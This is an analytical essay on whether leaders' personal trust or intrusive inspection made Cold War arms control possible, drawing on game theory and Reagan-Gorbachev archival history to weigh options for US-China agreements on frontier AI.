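# Personal trust between leaders and institutional verification in reaching AI agreements

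## The dispute over leaders and institutions

After four decades of building nuclear weapons against each other, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed between 1985 and 1991 to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles, cut their long-range arsenals, and let each other's inspectors in to watch. Scholars still disagree about why. Some credit the trust that President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev developed through repeated meetings. Others credit treaties and inspections that made cheating hard, so that trust mattered much less.

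The answer affects what the United States and China can do about frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have begun to reach understandings on it, including the safety channel described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If inspection can replace personal trust, two governments that lack that trust could start working on inspection now, but if trust has to come first, they should expect little from any agreement until their leaders get along better.

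### Trust, monitoring and verification

In an arms control agreement, states accept limits on weapons they could otherwise build, test or deploy. Each state might gain by cheating in secret while the others comply, so each wants a way to find out whether the others are cheating.

Monitoring is collecting information, and verification is judging from that information whether the other party is keeping the agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), a briefing for the US Congress, divides the work into five parts. Negotiators write treaty language that defines compliance. Monitoring systems collect data. Analysts sort the data and try to reconcile conflicts in it. Political leaders evaluate whether the result amounts to a breach. If they think it does, they have to resolve the matter by complaining, hearing the other side's explanation,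 responding with forces of their own, or leaving the treaty. The briefing calls the evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Even when a satellite has photographed a missile, officials have to decide whether the missile breaks the treaty and whether the breach is big enough to matter. American governments have called a treaty effectively verifiable when they expected to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, even if they might not detect every violation.

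National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring, chiefly by satellite, radar and signal interception. They work from outside the other state's territory, and governments would use them for intelligence even without a treaty. The phrase first appeared in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, according to SIPRI's *Verification* (1985), by the arms control scholar Allan Krass. On-site inspection puts foreign inspectors at the places where a state makes, keeps or destroys the items a treaty limits, and it happens only if the treaty provides for it.

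Much of the dispute comes from the difference between satellite monitoring and on-site inspection. A government can launch a satellite without its rival's permission, but inspecting a missile factory requires the rival to let foreign officers inside, where they may learn things unrelated to compliance. The harm this does is the disclosure cost of inspection. Krass described the American and Soviet governments as having sincere but opposite instincts about inspection. The Americans considered promises to disarm without adequate control empty gestures, while the Soviets considered inspection without disarmament, in the SIPRI volume's phrase, "tantamount to espionage".

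Leader trust is one leader's willingness to accept vulnerability because he or she expects a particular counterpart not to exploit it. In *Trust or verification?*, the fullest statement of the case for trust, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) judge trust by what a leader puts at risk, whatever he or she says about the counterpart. Vincent Keating and Jan Ruzicka object that people who really trust each other hardly feel vulnerable. Wheeler and colleagues answer that this may describe old allies such as the United States and Britain, but that enemies who are only beginning to trust each other know very well what they are risking.

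Trust can also be divided into trust in intentions, the belief that a counterpart means no harm, and trust in capacity, the belief that the counterpart can deliver what he or she promised, at home and after leaving office. A leader can have the first without the second, because a sincere president may still fail to get a treaty through the Senate. By early 1987 Gorbachev was largely convinced that Reagan was sincere, but Reagan's party had just lost the Senate, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened him, and he had less than two years left in office.

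The whole debate also draws on the idea of a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own defence frighten another into arming, though neither wants to attack. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for space-based defences against missiles, is a fair example. Reagan thought of it as a shield, but Gorbachev pointed out that a country behind a shield could strike first without fearing retaliation. Reassurance can help both states in a security dilemma, but if one of them does mean to attack, it can exploit the other's reassurance. Leaders have difficulty telling the two situations apart because they look much alike from outside.

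### From the 1983 walkout to START I

Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, give a detailed account of the four summits. The main events were these:

- Late 1983: The United States began deploying Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe in answer to new Soviet missiles, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks. Hunt and Reynolds place the walkout before the deployments, Wheeler and colleagues after them. The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power.
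- Geneva, 19–21 November 1985: Reagan and Gorbachev met for the first time. They signed no arms treaty, but declared together that "nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to meet again.
- Reykjavik, 11–12 October 1986: The two leaders came close to agreeing on the abolition of all their nuclear weapons. They parted without a deal because Gorbachev wanted research on SDI confined to laboratories and Reagan refused.
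- Washington, 7–10 December 1987: They signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 kilometres. That was only about five per cent of all their nuclear weapons, but no earlier treaty had abolished a whole category.
- Moscow, 29 May–2 June 1988: They exchanged the INF ratification documents, days after the Senate had approved the treaty. Gorbachev had hoped to sign a treaty on long-range weapons as well, and did not get one.
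- 1991: Gorbachev and Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, signed START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons under an elaborate monitoring regime. It stayed in force until December 2009, eighteen years after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist.

This sequence gives both camps some support. The INF Treaty followed two meetings between leaders who had begun as open enemies. But Reagan and Gorbachev did not conclude START, the more ambitious treaty, even when they were on first-name terms. Hunt and Reynolds put this down to resistance in both militaries, the slow Senate vote on INF, and the US Navy's refusal to give up its sea-launched cruise missiles.

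The slogan of the period was "trust, but verify". It rhymes in Russian (*doveryai, no proveryai*), and Reagan learned it from Suzanne Massie, a writer on Russian culture who had told him that Russians like to talk in proverbs. The proverb seems to be fairly young. Vladimir Dal's nineteenth-century collection has nothing like it, and an early printed version, "trust and verify", headed a *Pravda* article of February 1938 on how the Communist Party should manage its officials. Reagan used the line on Gorbachev in the first session at Reykjavik and again at the signing in Washington. *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (Reagan, 1987) records Gorbachev complaining that Reagan repeated it at every meeting, and Reagan replying that he liked it. Reagan then claimed that the treaty had "the most stringent verification regime in history". Later American officials have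 adapted the phrase, including Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, who proposed "distrust and verify" for China in 2020.

### Four positions

The proverb passes over the question of how trust and verification are related. Scholars and officials have given four main answers.

According to the first view, verification replaces trust. Governments check because they distrust each other, and they want more checking when they trust less. John Kerry, as Secretary of State, defended the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran on this ground, saying that not one sentence of it depended "on promises or trust". The history of satellites gives the view some support. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* recounts how advances in national technical means led the United States, by the late 1960s, to discuss limits that would have been unthinkable a decade earlier. On that account, the main change was in the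 equipment. But inspectors, unlike satellites, need the consent of the government they inspect. Krass also warned in 1985 that a government which assumes the other side is cheating will never find verification reassuring, because it will take a clean result as a sign of well-hidden cheating and ask for more inspection.

Wheeler and colleagues hold the opposite view, that trust must come before intrusive verification. A leader who admits foreign inspectors reveals secrets to a rival and exposes himself to opponents at home, so he will do it only if he already expects the rival not to take advantage. In 1986, for example, when Soviet leaders argued over whether their negotiator at a European security conference in Stockholm should accept inspections, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, accused him of "state treason". Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, gives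 a similar account from the American side. According to a summary of his book in The New York Review of Books, Reagan charmed Gorbachev into thinking that relations of trust were possible. Melvyn Leffler's *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) also ranks Reagan's emotional intelligence above his military build-up, though it makes him the junior partner to Gorbachev.

The best objections to this position come from other conflicts. In *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019), a debate about Wheeler's book *Trusting Enemies*, Janice Gross Stein raised two cases that challenge it. Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel disliked each other intensely but reached a peace that has lasted for decades. Trump and Kim Jong-un of North Korea met and praised each other warmly but reached no nuclear agreement. These cases suggest that trust between leaders is neither necessary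 nor sufficient for agreements in general. Wheeler, Baker and Considine make a narrower claim, that Gorbachev's trust in Reagan was necessary, but not sufficient, for the INF Treaty.

Reagan held that trust and verification are separate things and that an agreement needs both. Hunt and Reynolds take a similar view. In their account, the summits created goodwill, and the foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, then patiently turned it into a treaty. Even Wheeler and colleagues grant that two leaders who trusted each other could not have won over the doubters in their own governments without strict inspection. This is probably the easiest of the four positions to agree with and the hardest to test, because almost any successful agreement will contain some trust and some verification. It also does not help much in deciding where to begin when both are missing.

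The last position is that trust and verification both mattered less than power and economic need. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) argues that changes in the structure of world production put the Soviet Union under growing material pressure, and that Gorbachev's new ideas were largely a product of that pressure. Hunt and Reynolds put the burden of Soviet military spending at 20 or 30 per cent of national output, and quote Gorbachev warning his advisers shortly before Reykjavik that the country would lose a further arms race. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* adds evidence that Soviet leaders had capped the growth of military spending before Gorbachev came to power, which counts against the view that the change in Soviet policy began with him.

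English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, counters that Brooks and Wohlforth leave out the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. Wheeler and colleagues argue that Viktor Grishin or Grigory Romanov, who might have had Gorbachev's job, would have inherited the same economy in 1985 but would most likely have taken a more confrontational line. This seems a good reply, though limited. Poverty explains why a Soviet leader would want relief from the arms race better than it explains why he would seek it by letting American inspectors in. Suri, in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, concludes that any persuasive account needs both the leaders and the economic and social forces, which leaves open how much weight each should get.

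### Leaders who do not trust each other

Low-trust leadership is a situation in which each side doubts the other leader's intentions or ability to bind the state and successors. The term does not imply a judgment about which side deserves the doubt. It applied to both superpowers in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration was accusing Moscow of violating the 1972 agreements and each government assumed the other would cheat on the next agreement. It can also apply to the United States and China. An American official may doubt that Chinese laboratories would declare everything they run, while a Chinese official may doubt that one president's promise will survive the next election.

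### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory comes first because it can show when trusting a rival is worth the risk, given what each side wants and can observe. The facts about any actual pair of leaders have to come from other evidence.

Archives are historians' best evidence of what leaders believed at the time, and a useful check on what leaders remembered later. In his 1996 memoir, Gorbachev called his April 1987 meeting with Shultz a "milestone", but Wheeler and colleagues found that he had complained to the Politburo just after the meeting that Shultz had brought nothing new. Archives cannot show what would have happened under different circumstances. Wheeler and colleagues admit that they cannot say whether Gorbachev would have accepted inspectors at Stockholm if he had never met Reagan.

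Comparing agreements helps answer a different question, which is whether they lasted after the leaders who made them were gone. But there are few agreements to compare, and they differ in the weapons they covered and the periods in which they operated, as well as in their inspections. Statistical studies cover more cases but use cruder measures, since the number of summits or changes of leader is at best a proxy for trust. Experiments can vary one factor at a time, but their subjects usually have no experience leading a country.

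Technical studies can establish what inspectors could detect under an AI agreement and how much the inspected party would have to disclose. Whether a government would allow the inspections, and what happens after inspectors find something, are political questions. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that the resolution of compliance disputes under the ABM, INF and START treaties often depended more on politics than on technique.

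The current diplomacy between Washington and Beijing is the most relevant evidence, but it is also in some ways the weakest, because public warmth between leaders proves little. When Stein cited Trump's professions of trust in Kim, Wheeler replied that scholars had no transcripts, private letters or memoirs to check them against, and that one or both men might have been faking. The same caution applies to anything Trump and Xi say about each other. Expert proposals can show that an agreement between distrustful leaders is workable on paper, but they cannot show whether either government would sign it.

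## Theory: when it pays to trust a rival and when it pays to inspect

A government considering whether to limit its weapons has to decide before it knows what its rival will do. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this choice as a game, first in a 2000 article and then in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Much of the later work on trust between states builds on or disputes his model.

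### Kydd's game

The game has two kinds of state. A benign state likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile state likes cheating best. Each state knows its own kind but has to guess the other's. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to the other being benign.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) assigns payoffs to the choice between cooperating and competing. Either kind of state gets 0 if both sides compete, and −1 if it cooperates while the other competes. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from competing while the other cooperates, while a hostile state gets 1 and 2 respectively. A hostile state therefore does better by competing whatever the other side does. A benign state does best by matching the other side, and with these payoffs it should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of facing a benign partner is greater than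 0.5. Two benign states that each put the chance at 0.4 will compete even though both would prefer mutual cooperation, which is the security dilemma in its simplest form.

Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, think a state can hardly ever reassure a rival with a gesture. A hostile state will copy a low-risk gesture to lull its victim, and a frightened benign state will not dare to make a risky one. Kydd's answer was to let the states play twice, first for smaller stakes and then for larger ones. Both kinds of state lose equally when the other side exploits them, but only a hostile state gives something up by not cheating. Benign states are therefore always somewhat more willing to take the first step, and at some level of first-round stakes they will cooperate while hostile states cheat. Cooperation at that level is a costly signal, an action that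 reveals good intentions because a state with bad ones would give up too much by taking it.

Suppose each side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is benign. With the payoffs above, a hostile state will fake cooperation in the first round if the stakes there are less than two-thirds of those in the second, because it gives up little now for a chance to cheat on something bigger. A benign state will risk cooperating until the first-round stakes reach twice those of the second. Between these limits, a state that cooperates shows that it is benign. If that chance falls to one in ten, the limits become a fifth and a quarter, so the first-round stakes have to be small and within a narrow range. But there is always some gap between the limits, which is why Kydd could conclude that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

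Real signals rarely distinguish trustworthy rivals from untrustworthy ones as clearly as signals in a model do. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy. It expects a trustworthy rival to withdraw troops 80 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one 20 per cent of the time. If the rival withdraws them, the government should raise its estimate to about 73 per cent. If an untrustworthy rival would have been just as likely to withdraw them, the estimate should stay at 40 per cent, however welcome the withdrawal is. Kydd's main historical example was Gorbachev, who disengaged from Europe in ways that an expansionist Soviet leader would have considered too great a sacrifice.

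In an experiment by Yoder and Haynes, people were harder to reassure than the model predicts. The 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, played the game for money after being told the odds that a partner was benign. As Kydd predicted, pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were neither very low nor very high. But even at the best level of stakes, only a little over 40 per cent of these pairs cooperated. With high initial trust, the best figure was 54 per cent, whereas the model predicts 100 per cent. When players started with low trust, 60 to 80 per cent of benign pairs ended in conflict, even at middling stakes. Many players seem to have been too pessimistic. Those who refused to cooperate in the first round when cooperating would have earned them more also learned less from seeing a partner cooperate.

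The experiment's subjects were students, and Yoder and Haynes allow that officials may calculate better. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that costly signals alone can improve a relationship that begins with very little trust.

### A worked example

Signals work by changing what a government believes about its rival. Inspection can help even if the belief stays the same, because it limits the damage when the belief is wrong. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values.

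Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to a government, an arms race 0, and restraint while the rival secretly cheats −5. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will keep the agreement. The expected value of restraint is 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 5, which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.625. The government should therefore race even if it thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to keep the agreement.

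If inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheating in time, the government goes back to racing and gets 0 in those cases, and loses 5 in the rest. The expected loss from facing a cheat therefore falls from 5 to 1. Restraint is now worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 1, which is better than racing whenever *p* is above 0.25, so a government can expect to gain from the agreement even if its rival will probably cheat.

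Usually, however, the government also has to admit the other side's inspectors. If it loses 1 by disclosing information to them, the threshold rises to 0.5. If it loses 2, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the agreement is harder to reach than it would be without inspection.

| Arrangement | Expected value of restraint | Restraint pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 8*p* − 5 | 0.625 |
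| Inspection, no disclosure cost | 4*p* − 1 | 0.25 |
| Inspection, disclosure cost of 1 | 4*p* − 2 | 0.5 |
| Inspection, disclosure cost of 2 | 4*p* − 3 | 0.75 |

With a disclosure cost of 1, inspection is worthwhile only when the government's trust in its rival is between 0.5 and 0.75. Below 0.5, the government should race anyway. Above 0.75, it does better without inspectors, because it would give up secrets to guard against a danger it considers unlikely.

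Leaders also leave office. Suppose the government trusts the rival's current leader at 0.9 but would trust a successor at only 0.3, and there is an even chance that keeping the agreement will fall to the successor. Average trust is then 0.6. Restraint without inspection is worth −0.2, so the government should refuse it. With inspection and a loss of 1 from disclosure, restraint is worth 0.4, so the government should accept. If the current leader were certain to stay, the government would prefer to do without inspectors. So asking a trusted leader for inspections need not be an insult, since the government may want them in case a successor takes over.

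The averaging assumes that the government cannot leave when the successor arrives. If it could leave immediately and without loss, restraint without inspection would be worth 1.1, half of what it is worth with today's leader, and the agreement would be worthwhile after all. Few arms agreements allow this, because a country that has destroyed its missiles needs years to replace them, and a new leader might cheat for some time before anyone noticed.

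### Why inspection is hard to agree on

The harm from disclosure mattered most in the example, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a general theory around it. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, though rivals could in principle agree to keep the same balance of power for much less. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its compliance can open its territory to inspectors. They argue that if inspectors can see enough, "there is no need for trust".

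In their model one state might arm, and another watches it and can respond with a build-up of its own or with war. A deal has to meet two requirements. The watching state must see enough to catch cheating quickly. It must also not learn so much about the other's defences that it would gain more by exploiting the knowledge than by keeping the deal. There are then three possible outcomes:

- If satellites and spies can see enough from outside, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors.
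- If they need inspectors, and the inspectors would learn little besides compliance, an open deal is possible.
- If any inspection good enough to catch cheating would also expose the inspected state to attack, there is no deal.

When inspection reveals only whether a state is complying, some deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. Perfect monitoring leaves the watching state no worse off than it would be without an agreement, because it learns at once if the other state arms and can respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. As long as the deal holds, both states save the cost of arming.

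The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon and the country. Inspectors have to look harder for things that are small, quick to make, or easily mistaken for civilian goods, and Vaynman and Volpe note in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that almost all technology has some civilian use. Inspections also do more harm where the restricted item is kept near other secrets. For example, inspectors would visit a few large plants to check a ban on producing nuclear material, but they might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into bombs, because the work is small in scale and can pass for ordinary explosives testing.

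Coe and Vaynman tested the theory in three settings. One was Iraq between 1990 and 2003, where American intelligence could not tell from outside whether Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his banned weapons, so only very intrusive inspection would have reassured Washington. But Saddam lived in the palaces inspectors wanted to search, and the office that concealed his weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and, by some reports, used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam obstructed the inspectors even though he had suspended the programmes by 1996. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons.

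Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspection, because nobody could build a battleship unnoticed. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and the powers never agreed on any. In 1932 the British Admiralty worried that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have realised that Britain could not honour its guarantee against a German attack.

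Cold War talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but similar talks later produced SALT I. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. The INF negotiations tested the argument about inspectors, since satellites could not keep track of missiles on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round of talks, its negotiators proposed continuous inspection at one factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were mainly protecting themselves from embarrassment. Both governments came to see the trade-off as mild and signed the treaty.

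These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That share measures the size of the cases, so it does not show that the trade-off explains 40 per cent of the failures to control arms. Coe and Vaynman also judge the trade-off by what officials believed about it, and those beliefs are hard to separate from trust. Saddam feared inspectors because of what he expected Washington to do with their findings. Soviet leaders stopped fearing them in the same years that Gorbachev was getting to know Reagan, and Wheeler and his co-authors think the two men's meetings were the reason. The model cannot settle this, because it assumes that each state already knows what the other wants.

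The worked example changes if the harm from disclosure depends on whether the rival is trustworthy. Suppose a government loses nothing by disclosing to a trustworthy rival and 2 by disclosing to an untrustworthy one. The threshold with inspection is then 0.5. If the loss is 4 instead, the threshold rises to 0.625, the same as without inspectors. A government that trusts its rival more will expect to lose less by letting inspectors in. Trust and inspection are therefore not really substitutes in this case, and a government with very little trust may need better-designed inspections before it can accept any.

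Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could use a third party that reports on compliance and keeps everything else secret. That would remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it. The UN inspections in Iraq gave Saddam little reason to believe this. Better remote sensing avoids the problem by reducing the need for inspectors. Open societies also have an easier time because outsiders can already learn so much about them.

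### What happens when a leader leaves

Turnover was a danger in the worked example, but it can also repair relations. McGillivray and Smith's *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* starts with two countries repeatedly playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. In the standard solution, each cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. With payoffs of 4 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual cheating and 1 for being cheated, this threat deters both from cheating if they value the next period at least half as much as the present one.

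McGillivray and Smith direct the punishment at the leader instead of the country. A country that has been cheated refuses to cooperate with the leader who did it, and resumes cooperation once that leader has gone. Citizens can then end the punishment by replacing their leader, and will do so if replacing leaders is easy. A leader who cheats therefore risks losing office as well as future cooperation. If office is worth 10 on the same scale, cooperation holds even when leaders value the next period at only about 9 per cent of the present one. Even voters who wanted the leader to cheat will remove him or her afterwards to restore good relations.

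This works only if citizens on both sides can remove their leaders easily. If either leader is secure in office, the requirement goes back to one half. Targeting the leader would therefore do little to make the United States and China keep an agreement, since no Chinese voter can remove Xi Jinping. The theory's other prediction would still apply, and relations that one leader had spoiled should recover when that leader left. McGillivray and Smith give the example of Jordan, which lost economic ties with the Gulf states after it refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When King Hussein died in February 1999, those states quickly offered money and trade, even though his son Abdullah seemed likely to change little.

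One anecdote is weak evidence for the theory, which also assumes that a single leader is responsible for everything a country does. If a government believed that its rival's army or intelligence service had cheated, a new president would give it little reason to resume cooperation. McGillivray and Smith's *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (2005) extends the theory to countries that cannot fully observe each other's behaviour.

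In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman also expects political change to help, but for a different reason. She has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and argues that upheaval at home makes a country harder for others to read. If a government was sure its rival would cheat, new doubt makes an agreement worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman calls this risking. If the government was sure its rival would behave, new doubt gives it a reason to put informal arrangements in writing, with some light reporting, which she calls hedging.

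The worked example can reproduce risking if trust rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Restraint without inspection still loses, but restraint with inspection becomes worthwhile if the disclosure cost is below 0.6. Vaynman applies the idea to the INF Treaty. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate and how much verification the treaty needed. She thinks such doubts, on both sides, probably made the treaty possible, because Soviet hostility was no longer certain enough to rule out the risk of a well-inspected agreement.

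### Trust in a person and trust in a state

All the theories so far treat trust as an estimate of risk. Nicholas Wheeler calls this calculative trust and thinks it leaves out the most important thing, the relationship between the leaders. According to the discussion of his book in Jervis and colleagues, he holds that a signal is costly only if the recipient thinks so. A leader convinced of the enemy's bad faith will see a concession as a trick, so a gesture cannot begin the process by itself. The leaders first need a relationship in which they can read each other's gestures correctly.

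*Trust in Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, a short essay Wheeler wrote before Trump's first meeting with Kim Jong-un, describes how such a relationship might develop. First, each leader has to recognise that their own actions may have frightened the other. They then meet, and if the meeting goes well they begin to form a personal bond. In its full form, which Wheeler calls bonded trust, each leader cares about the other's security and no longer calculates the chance of betrayal, so neither is still estimating *p* from the worked example.

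Wheeler studied three pairs of leaders, and only one pair, Reagan and Gorbachev, bonded and also reached an agreement. Atal Bihari Vajpayee of India and Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan came to trust each other at their third meeting, but Pakistan's generals wrecked the result. Barack Obama and Ayatollah Ali Khamenei of Iran never met. Wheeler also grants that George H. W. Bush kept calculating the risks of dealing with Gorbachev after their friendly summit at Malta in 1989. Bush and Gorbachev later signed START I, so it seems leaders can conclude a major treaty without fully bonding.

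Critics have mostly answered Wheeler with examples of other pairs of leaders, but Keren Yarhi-Milo, writing in the same roundtable, found his logic circular. In his theory, leaders must judge each other trustworthy before they can bond, but they need the bond to judge correctly. She added that the theory explains past friendships well but cannot predict which meetings will produce new ones, or how trust spreads from two leaders to their governments.

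In *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, Holmes (2018) draws on neuroscience and psychology to argue that people can often read each other's intentions in person, which scholars of international relations usually assume is impossible. He applies this argument to diplomacy from the Munich conference of 1938 to the end of the Cold War. If he is right, leaders have a way to judge each other before they bond, and they can learn something important from a conversation even when the other side gives up nothing.

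Munich is also the obvious difficulty, because Neville Chamberlain met Hitler and came away deceived. In a review of *Trusting Enemies*, van de Wetering (2018) complains that Wheeler hardly deals with the case. She cites research suggesting that Chamberlain either believed Hitler was sincere or picked up the right cues and failed to act on them. Either possibility should worry a leader preparing for a summit. And if hostile leaders can fake warmth convincingly, as Wheeler allowed that Trump or Kim might have done, the other side learns no more from a friendly meeting than from any other signal that is easy to fake.

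Ku and Mitzen (2022), in *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, argue that leaders at a summit also depend on a kind of trust they seldom notice. When Reagan and Gorbachev shook hands at Geneva, everyone watching took it for granted that two states were shaking hands and that a leader's signature would commit a country. Ku and Mitzen call this system trust, which is confidence that the world of states exists and will continue, and compare it to the confidence that gives paper money its value. Without it, they argue, any understanding the two leaders reached at Geneva would have had passing effects at most, and might even have been destabilising.

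System trust is present at nearly every summit, including the failures, so it cannot explain why some succeed. Ku and Mitzen accept that it gives no precise predictions. Their argument is more useful as a warning that leaders who rely on personal friendship while weakening their own ministries may trust each other completely and still have trouble making a promise that outlasts them.

### Where the predictions conflict

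Kydd and Wheeler disagree about whether a large, risky concession can change the mind of a rival the leader has never met. On Kydd's theory it should, but on Wheeler's the rival will probably dismiss it as a trick. Kydd would expect a warm meeting without concessions to change nothing, while Holmes would expect the leaders to learn a good deal from it. Historians with access to the records can check whether leaders changed their minds after a meeting or after a costly act, though the order may not settle the matter when the two fall close together.

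Scholars also disagree about when a government will admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman expect it to do so when the procedures expose less of what it wants to hide, whoever the leaders are. Wheeler and his co-authors expect it to do so when its leader has come to trust the other leader. Their view could be compatible with Vaynman's finding that governments need less monitoring when they are confident of each other, despite the apparent conflict. She is mainly describing the side that wants to inspect, while they are describing the side that has to admit inspectors. More trust could make a government more willing to accept inspection even as it reduces the other side's demand for it.

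The theories differ most clearly about what happens after a trusted leader leaves. An agreement held together by personal trust should weaken unless that trust has spread to the rest of the government. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that an inspected agreement should survive as long as inspectors can still detect cheating while learning little else. McGillivray and Smith expect a change of leader to end old grudges, and Vaynman expects the uncertainty it creates to make new agreements more likely.

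The theories imply different first moves for two leaders who distrust each other. Wheeler would have them meet, but expect little until they began to understand each other's fears. Kydd would have one of them take a step small enough that their country could survive if the other side exploited it, but large enough that a hostile government would not take it. Coe and Vaynman would have engineers work on inspections that reveal less, which the two governments could begin before their leaders trusted each other.

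## Archives: how the Soviet Union came to accept inspectors

For forty years Soviet governments kept American inspectors away from their missiles. In the spring of 1987 Gorbachev offered more inspection than the Americans themselves were willing to accept. He could do so because he had come to trust Reagan, if Wheeler and his co-authors are right, or because the two governments had found a way to inspect missiles that revealed little else, if Coe and Vaynman are right. Both sides have since released enough records for historians to follow the change almost month by month, but the record has a serious gap. Savranskaya and Blanton point out in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the archives of the Soviet General Staff are still closed, so most of what historians know about the officers who resisted comes from memoirs and interviews.

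### Geneva and the abolition plan

In 1985, neither Reagan nor Gorbachev expected much of the other. Reagan wrote in an internal memorandum that Gorbachev was "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals". Gorbachev's interpreter, Pavel Palazchenko, remembered pessimism in Moscow about relations with Washington while Reagan remained president.

Reagan and Gorbachev quarrelled in the formal sessions at Geneva that November, and Gorbachev asked whether the Americans took the Soviets for idiots. Their private talks went better and ran over time. Hunt and Reynolds quote Gorbachev, who later recalled a "spark of electric mutual trust", and Reagan, who told his chief of staff that evening, "You could almost get to like the guy". Anatoly Chernyaev, soon to be Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, was more measured, writing in his diary that the arms race was going on as before but that he could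 see a turning point in international relations.

On 15 January 1986, in his first large move after Geneva, Gorbachev publicly proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The first stage would halve long-range weapons and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. The plan came from Marshal Akhromeyev rather than the reformers around Gorbachev. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Akhromeyev had a few officers draft it in secret in the spring and summer of 1985, before Gorbachev had met Reagan, and then waited for a good moment to present it. General Viktor Starodubov, an arms control expert, later said that Akhromeyev saw an advantage even if the Americans unexpectedly agreed, since Soviet conventional forces were stronger.

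The planners decided the time was right after Geneva, where Gorbachev had discovered that Reagan also wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev took up the plan eagerly. His spokesman Andrei Grachev thought Gorbachev had also trapped his generals, who could hardly oppose deep cuts after proposing abolition themselves.

In Washington the plan divided the government. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "essentially warmed-over Soviet ideas" in a memorandum that the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has released. Reagan's first reaction, according to his adviser Paul Nitze, was to ask why they should wait until 2000. But his formal reply took more than a month and dealt only with medium-range missiles. Gorbachev concluded, and went on believing, that the Americans had dismissed the plan as propaganda. He did not know how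 seriously Reagan, who shared his unusual goal, had taken it.

### Stockholm, 1986

Relations then got worse. The United States bombed Libya in April 1986, and that spring Shevardnadze declined to meet Shultz. According to Chernyaev, those around Gorbachev felt that the hand he had held out was "left suspended in mid-air". On 26 April a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the first significant information about the scale of the disaster came from Sweden, days before Moscow admitted it. Hunt and Reynolds argue that the accident made Gorbachev more determined to abolish nuclear weapons and strengthened the case for *glasnost*, his policy of openness.

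Gorbachev first agreed to foreign inspection during these unpromising months. Since early 1984 the Stockholm conference had been discussing how to make a surprise attack in Europe less likely, mainly by having countries announce their military manoeuvres in advance. Western governments also wanted the right to send inspectors. The General Staff, the Defence Ministry and the KGB all objected, and in this dispute Akhromeyev accused the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, of treason. Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky overrode them. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that September that the Soviet Union had for the first time accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory.

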